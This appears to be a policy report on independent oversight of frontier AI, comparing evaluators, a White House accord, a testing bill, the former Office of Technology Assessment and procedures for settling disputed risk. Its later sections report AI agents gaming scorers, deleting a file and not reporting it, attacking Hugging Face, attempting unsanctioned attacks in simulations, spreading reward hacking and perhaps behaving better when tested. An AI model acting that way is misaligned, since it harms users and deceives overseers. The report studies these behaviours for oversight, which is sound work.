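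An earlier METR review had no redactions, even though Anthropic then had the right to veto it. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on a document that Anthropic had written. The two cases suggest that the more an evaluator sees, the less of its evidence it can show to anyone else. Readers then have to trust METR as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic. METR's terms reduce this problem a little, because METR may disclose that a redaction took place and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

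METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host. It accepted Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). This is some evidence of independence, though the disagreement was mild and did not require Anthropic to stop doing anything.

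In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". Some of METR's staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a building with employees of some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any power it has. The October terms, announced a month later, removed the veto, but METR is still there by Anthropic's invitation.

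Money is less of a problem in this case. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, and raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in the six months to August. But David Sacks complained that METR is intertwined with Anthropic's investors as well as its staff, so a sceptic would still want to know who those sources are.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that Altman had promised more in September: access like an employee's. Several assessors are useful because one can catch another's mistake. However, METR now works with both companies, so anyone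 who distrusts METR has a reason to doubt the checks on both.

### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for at each company. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives their reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

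At a December meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed on deadlines. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day, according to the text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

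Each company chooses its own auditor, and the findings go to its own board. The Accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator, and Anthropic and OpenAI have presented their embedded evaluators as a way to meet this commitment. If the other signatories hire ordinary consultants instead, all six companies could comply and still receive very different levels of scrutiny.

Democrats have little reason to see the White House as a neutral supervisor of the process. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force. Both are Trump appointees. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. It also reported that Trump was considering a separate ten-person board to police AI safety. Such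 a board could include members chosen by Democrats, but Trump did not name any candidates.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would replace voluntary testing with mandatory testing. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers could not release a model without taking part, and they would have to hand over information on request, including the model's code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

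This would solve the problem of access. It would also give the programme more power than any evaluator has now, and put it under an energy secretary whom the president appoints and can dismiss. The bill has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, but the programme would have no party balance. A future secretary could quietly weaken the tests or use them against a disfavoured company. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

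### The Office of Technology Assessment

For more than twenty years Congress had its own office to advise it on disputed technical questions. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members felt outmatched by the experts who worked for the president. A board of twelve members of Congress governed it, six from each chamber, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board chose the director, who served a six-year term.

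A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could also ask on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. If the board approved, OTA's staff assembled an advisory panel of academics, companies and campaigners, who often opposed each other. The panel criticised the work but did not have to endorse it, so no panel member could hold up a study by refusing to sign. The staff then wrote a report that set out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one, and the board voted on whether to release it.

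This procedure separated questions of fact from policy decisions, so a legislator who disliked regulation could accept OTA's facts without having to accept a regulatory proposal too.

OTA had to earn its reputation for balance. In its first years, critics accused it of serving Senator Edward Kennedy, the Democrat who first chaired its board. Later directors worked to make it more neutral, but some conservatives resented its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. One of them, published in 1988, found a significant probability that the shield would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war.

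After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they looked for savings in Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, and its critics thought it was slow and that other agencies could do its work. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led an effort to save it, and the House voted to keep a smaller version. The Senate did not agree, and OTA closed in September 1995.

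Resentment of particular reports may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Congress also made deep cuts to its committee staff and to its auditing agency, the General Accounting Office, which suggests that many members mainly wanted to save money. OTA was easy to cut because it served committees and most members had little to do with it. Its governing board, with six members from each party, did not protect it because a simple majority in each chamber controlled its budget.

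Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so reviving it requires only money. Rush Holt, a Democratic representative and physicist, tried repeatedly to get it funded, and the House rejected another attempt in 2018. In 2019 House appropriators included $6 million for it, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Instead, Congress's auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), set up a larger science and technology team that year, which writes assessments for Congress, including some on AI. The head of the GAO serves a 15-year term, which gives the office some protection from elections. The campaign to revive OTA helped restore part of its function but not its shared board.

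### How the bodies compare

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication | Acceptance by both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | Commerce Department | Congress, $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements | The administration | Both support its existence |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British taxpayers | Voluntary agreements | British government | Survived a change of government in Britain; untested in the US |
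| International AI Safety Report | Governments and a scientific chair | Mainly the British government | Published research | The chair and writers | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites it | METR's donors | Close to an employee's | METR, but Anthropic can redact | Sacks disputes its independence |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI invites them | Unclear | An agreed scope | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact and request delays | Too early to tell |
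| Auditors under the Accord | Each company | Each company | Not yet settled | They report to the company's board | Too early to tell |
| Hawley-Blumenthal programme (proposed) | Energy secretary | Congress | Compulsory | Energy Department | One sponsor from each party |
| OTA (closed in 1995) | Equal numbers from each party in Congress | Congress | Public information and voluntary help | The shared board | Broad for years, but not enough to save it |

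No existing body has both access to unreleased models and a board that both parties appoint. Congress could create one by giving such a board the powers in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but it would have to decide what happens when the board ties. On an evenly split board, neither party can act alone, but either can block a report if all its members vote together. The Federal Election Commission, which has six seats and needs four votes to act, often deadlocks for this reason. If reports were published automatically after 30 days unless a majority voted to withhold them, a tie would lead to publication.

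### Support for independent review by party

The clearest party figures come from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, in which 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents supported a formal review process. The margin of error for the whole sample was 4.2 points, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. If about a third of respondents were Republicans, the margin for them alone was about 7 points, so a majority of Republicans almost certainly supported the process. Independents and Republicans supported it at about the same rate, which suggests that Democrats were unusually enthusiastic rather than that Republicans were unusually reluctant.

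Other polls, such as September's Quinnipiac University Poll, show high support without breaking it down by party. In that poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards, and 30% went further and wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a problem for any arrangement in which a company picks its own examiner.

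These questions don't show whom people would trust to do the reviewing. Pew found that Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in the government to regulate AI under Biden, and more under Trump. Approval of "a formal review process" may therefore fall among whichever party does not control it. A pollster could test this by describing the same review to everyone but randomly varying who appoints the reviewers: the president, the companies, or a board with equal numbers from each party. If both parties supported the review about equally when the board appointed the reviewers, and the president's opponents supported it more than when he appointed them, the case for reviving OTA's design would be much stronger.

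### The case against a new body

The people who best understand frontier models mostly work, or have worked, for the companies that build them. A new agency would have to hire them, and some would expect to return to the industry later. Burns's brief directorship shows the difficulty, since his time at Anthropic gave him both expertise and an apparent conflict of interest. Waiting periods between jobs and a ban on owning shares would help, but they would also make it harder to recruit people who can earn far more elsewhere.

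Payment is easier to fix. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies earned their fees from the sellers of the securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many that later failed. In Gujarat, India, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative by randomly assigning auditors to factories, paying them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecking some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The six signatories of the Accord could copy this by paying into a fund and letting someone else choose their auditors, although there are fewer qualified auditors for AI than for factory pollution.

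Delay is a more serious objection for AI than it was for most of OTA's subjects. OTA often took a year or two over a study, and a frontier model would be obsolete by then. METR has shown that faster work is possible. It published its November assessment a week after its eleven weeks at Anthropic ended. A permanent body could work at that speed on individual models and write slower reports on questions that outlast them, such as how to recognise deception. But if the law forbade release until the body had finished, an understaffed agency could hold back useful products without finding anything wrong with them. A deadline would prevent that, but some models would be released unexamined.

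Conservatives may also suspect that the experts on any panel will share the same politics. American scientists are much more likely to be Democrats than Republicans, and many AI safety researchers know each other socially. This can affect which dangers they choose to measure and how much evidence they demand before calling a model safe, though it does not make their measurements wrong. OTA addressed this problem by having politicians of both parties approve the questions and by putting opponents on the advisory panels. Kahan's experiment on the HPV vaccine gives some reason to think this would help with the public too, since readers stopped dividing when the expert who seemed to share their values argued for the other side. It would not help if the conservative members of a panel were there only for show.

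A weak examination could also be worse than none if it shielded a company from scrutiny. Gyges thought calling METR a meaningful check looked like an attempt to evade real oversight, and a customer who hears that a model has passed an audit may not ask what the auditor left out. Evaluators can reduce this danger by listing what they did not test and which conclusions they can't support in public, as METR did in November. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) makes a related criticism of the government, arguing that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI. Libertarians who expect agencies to serve powerful insiders could accept much of that criticism but would draw the opposite conclusion about whether the government should do more.

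## Procedures for investigating a disputed risk

In spring 2023, 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI could wipe out humanity spent eight weeks trying to find out why. They learned to explain each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly changed. A testing body that both parties trusted could have the same problem, because even with good access to a model, people would still have to decide which question to ask and how far the answer should change their minds. Researchers have tried several procedures for making these decisions, and one older proposal, the science court, never reached a government trial.

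### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would support each side. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) applied this method to the partisan question of how political ideology relates to people's willingness to change their beliefs when they see evidence. The opposing sides agreed on two studies with 6,181 participants in total.

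The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, used a version of the method on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how it worked:

1. FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject.
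2. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a near-total, lasting collapse of civilisation by 2100.
3. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each of them also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise that person's views.
4. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that events would mostly answer by 2030 and whose answers might change people's estimates. FRI turned the best into forecasting questions.
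5. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. That fall is weak evidence of the effect of debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that governments and the public had begun to pay to AI that spring.

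Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When FRI asked participants for the other side's best arguments, each group gave roughly the same arguments its opponents had given. The groups also agreed that there was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at most economically important mental work.

#### How little the agreed questions explained

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from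 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

This is partly because consistent forecasters can't expect their estimates to move in a particular direction. If they put the risk at 0.1%, they can see at most a one-in-ten chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. A sceptic can therefore be entirely open to evidence and still expect to remain sceptical.

Trust explains another part of the disagreement. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI follow human intentions, halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Sceptics would pay more attention to a change among superforecasters. A change of mind by someone whose reasoning you respect suggests that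 they have seen something important, so this pattern needn't be tribal loyalty.

The participants also had different ideas of how the world works. Sceptics expected large changes to take a long time and gave little weight to long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out others. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) of a wider set of disasters, including huge falls in population or well-being, occurring within the next thousand years.

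FRI asked whether, by 2030, the share of people calling AI a top priority for the president and Congress would be at least twice as large in one party as in the other. The concerned group and the sceptics both put the chance at 20%. They disagreed much more about whether the US government would require testing before release by 2030, which the concerned group put at 80% and the sceptics at 10%. Learning the answer to either question would not have changed the typical participant's estimate of the danger.

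There are two reasons for some caution about these results. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff recommended participants for the concerned group. Some answers were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes considering what they would think if AI killed people in two escalating incidents, their median estimate of catastrophe rose to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, it fell to 17%, perhaps because they had thought more about how governments would respond.

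The study shows that capable people can spend dozens of hours on this subject in good faith without converging. FRI chose them for their views on AI, not their party, so a group of Republicans and Democrats might converge more or less than they did. The study also predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether three years of events had narrowed their disagreement more than eight weeks of argument did.

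### Forecasts that events have tested

In 2022, FRI ran a larger tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also asked about nearer events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers forecasts by 169 people on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so their track records are no reason to prefer one group's extinction forecasts to the other's.

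Both groups could be wrong in the same direction. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. However, someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating how dangerous it is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions that resolve in 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

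FRI now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of experts and the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date at which surveyed researchers expected human-level AI moved from 2061 in an earlier survey to 2047 in one from 2023. They may have learned from recent progress, or followed an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. Because a panel returns to the same people, it can show who changed their forecasts, and after which events. By June 2026 LEAP had repeated one of its original questions for the first time, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

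At least one LEAP question now has an answer. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with the company's model Claude. FRI could now compare how much the people who thought this unlikely revise their other forecasts. If it also recorded their party, it could check whether Republican and Democratic experts respond to the unexpected result in the same way.

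Some of the disagreement may come from asking people to state the risk as a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. Similarly, a sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a worried person who counts every danger nobody has ruled out could give very different numbers from the same evidence. Asking each of them for a minimum and a maximum would show whether they disagree about the evidence or only about how to count what they don't know.

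### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" in 1967. By 1976, when a presidential task force he chaired published a detailed plan for trying it out, people were calling it a science court.

Under the plan, the court would consider only the factual part of a dispute on which the government had to make a decision. Each side would have an advocate, usually a scientist, who would submit a list of factual claims. The other side would accept or challenge each one. Accepted claims would go straight into the record, and the advocates would argue the rest at a hearing with cross-examination. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the dispute. They would publish what they thought the evidence showed and how certain it was, but would not recommend a policy.

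Officials and scientists discussed the idea at a large meeting in Virginia that September, but no agency ever ran the planned trial. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. Whether a chemical causes cancer in rats is a factual question, but choosing to have a court examine cancer rather than, say, lost jobs already favours one side. Some scientists also feared that a verdict would make an uncertain conclusion look final, and that advocates would try to win rather than establish the facts.

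Minnesota came close to holding a science court in the late 1970s, when the governor proposed one on the health effects of a high-voltage power line that farmers were fighting. Many of the farmers also objected to losing land for a line they thought unnecessary, and the two sides never agreed on terms for the court. A serious problem with the design is that a court that considers only facts has little to offer people whose main complaint is about something else, and it can't make them attend.

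The exchange of claims might still be useful without any judges. Dario Amodei and David Sacks could each list the factual statements his case depends on. Both would presumably accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They would dispute whether a swarm could hold a large part of the internet by September 2027, and whether the threat of lawsuits already makes developers careful enough. The lists would not include whether the country should slow down. This would produce a short public record of what investigators needed to find out, and it would embarrass anyone who later denied a point they had accepted.

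### Public deliberation

Procedures for experts leave out the voters politicians answer to. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to find out what people would recommend after hearing both sides. Respondents read a short briefing on a proposal, rate arguments for and against it, and then give their recommendation. In its 2025 exercise on AI, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured government testing and auditing of AI systems.

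This result agrees with the ordinary polls, which also found majorities for independent review in both parties. It is somewhat better evidence because respondents had read the case against the policies before they answered. But they did so alone and online, and they gave their recommendations only at the end, so the exercise can't show how much the briefing changed their minds. They also didn't hear which politicians supported each proposal, which they would in a real campaign.

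Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, adds discussion to an opinion survey. Organisers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together in small moderated groups. The groups question experts who disagree with each other, and then everyone takes the survey again. In 2023 Meta commissioned a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants became more positive about AI's effects. The subject was how chatbots should behave, so we can learn little from it about loss of control. Meta also had an obvious interest in the answers.

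America in One Room is a better guide to partisan effects. This 2019 event brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other familiar disputes. Support for the most partisan proposals fell, especially in the party that had favoured them, and participants rated the other party's supporters more warmly. A comparison group that did not attend changed much less. Nobody has published a similar result by party for the danger of advanced AI. The weekend also affected only the people who attended. A politician who cites such an event is telling other voters what they might think if they had the time, and they may resent that.

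### Commitments made before the result is known

Both sides commit in advance to a measurement, a level that would call for a response, and what that response would be, while they still disagree about what the measurement will show. This makes the result harder to dismiss, because people who already know a result can usually find a reason why it doesn't matter.

Disagreement can even make such a bargain easier to reach. For example, FRI asked whether an evaluator would find that models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. A bill could require developers to get a licence if that happens by 2030, and let some existing reporting duties expire if it doesn't. The median sceptic in the study would expect looser rules with 99% probability, while the median concerned participant would see a 25% chance of a licensing requirement that Congress would otherwise never pass. But a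 negative result would lower the concerned side's median estimate of catastrophe only to about 23%, so that side could reasonably give up some reporting duties but not its main protections.

Congress has tried automatic consequences before. In 2011 it scheduled cuts to military and domestic spending that would take effect if a joint committee failed to agree on how to reduce the deficit. The committee failed, and the cuts began in March 2013 even though leaders of both parties disliked them. But the spending limits lasted only until a majority supported changing them, and Congress loosened them several times over the next six years.

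AI companies have made similar promises about their own models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, which works in the company's favor. It can also be hard to tell when a model has crossed one, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over an early warning threshold showed. If the two sides in Congress wrote a trigger that vague, they would argue about whether a model had met it instead of arguing about the policy. Amodei's proposal that an agency should hold back models above a set level of capability would depend on how precisely Congress defined that level.

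### Turning a slogan into a test

People can argue for years about the claim that "AI agents cannot be trusted to follow instructions" because it is unclear which agents, what instructions and how much trust are meant. Researchers already measure part of it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, told to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

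An invented pair of opponents, a worried senator and a sceptical investor, might agree on these terms:

| Term | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | An agent doing ordinary work alone cheats in more than 5% of runs |
| Models | The strongest public model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI on a fixed date |
| Tasks | New scenarios, half from each side, which the developers don't see beforehand |
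| Tester | An outside body acceptable to both, with people from each side checking a sample of its judgements |
| Threshold | The whole margin of error must lie above or below 5% |
| Senator's prediction | At least three of the four models are above it |
| Investor's prediction | At most one is above it |

Gray Swan's figures suggest what would happen. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Two of the four rates are above 5% and two are below, so neither prediction would come true. The senator would have to stop generalizing about "AI agents", and the investor would have to explain Grok's high rate.

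The margin of error would make even this modest result inconclusive. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the range was 1.2% to 7.8%. Fable's result is probably about as uncertain, in which case nobody could tell which side of the line it was on. If precision depends mainly on the number of scenarios, settling a case as close as 4.1% would take roughly 340 scenarios instead of 25. It would be easier to agree beforehand that a result this close counts for neither side.

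Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate in the tracker, 62.8%. The gap between the two Google models suggests that AI agents don't inevitably cheat often, and that developers can build models that seldom cheat on these tasks. This gives the investor a reason for optimism and the senator a standard to hold other models to.

Our investor and senator would want someone other than Gray Swan to repeat the test. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the first four places, though nothing suggests that Gray Swan favoured them.

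#### What the percentages leave open

Whether a 0.8% cheating rate is low depends on the job. If the chance is the same each time, an agent with that rate has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. That may be tolerable for an agent that sorts photographs but not for one that pays invoices. The rate at work could be lower than in the tests, because the test scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat and most everyday tasks may not. It could also be higher, if models recognise a test and behave better during it.

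The count may be too low. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the agents' records can miss cases. NIST likewise warns that its figures show what its tools detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

A test of agents working alone would also miss how they behave in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In one experiment, 34% cheated even though an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages, so the senator could reasonably ask for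 a second test with groups. The investor could rightly reply that they had agreed to test a different claim, so they would need new terms and new predictions.

Cheating is also different from loss of control. An agent that deletes the wrong file is a nuisance, but it is several steps away from an agent that nobody can stop. FRI's experience suggests asking, before running a test, how much each possible result would change the two people's estimates of the danger they care about. If the answer is "hardly at all", the test won't settle their argument, though it may still help someone choose an agent.

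### Dangers that nobody can test in full

Releasing a swarm of agents onto the real internet to see whether it could take over would be irresponsible, so investigators have to use sealed networks or simulations. For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers used other AI models to imitate an entire computer environment, so nothing the agent tried could put outside systems at risk. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated least of the models in Gray Swan's tests. These results don't conflict, because the versions and tasks were different, but someone who read only one of them would get a very different impression of OpenAI's agents from someone who read only the other.

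Simulations are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If an agent attacks in a simulation, it is at least disposed to try. If it doesn't, it may be harmless, or it may have detected the environment was fake, or the testers may not have thought of the situation that would have led it to attack. People who expect danger and people who don't will resolve that uncertainty differently, as FRI's two groups did.

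People can accept the same result and still weigh the danger differently. They can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the facts. One of FRI's sceptics thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy, because both were far too high.
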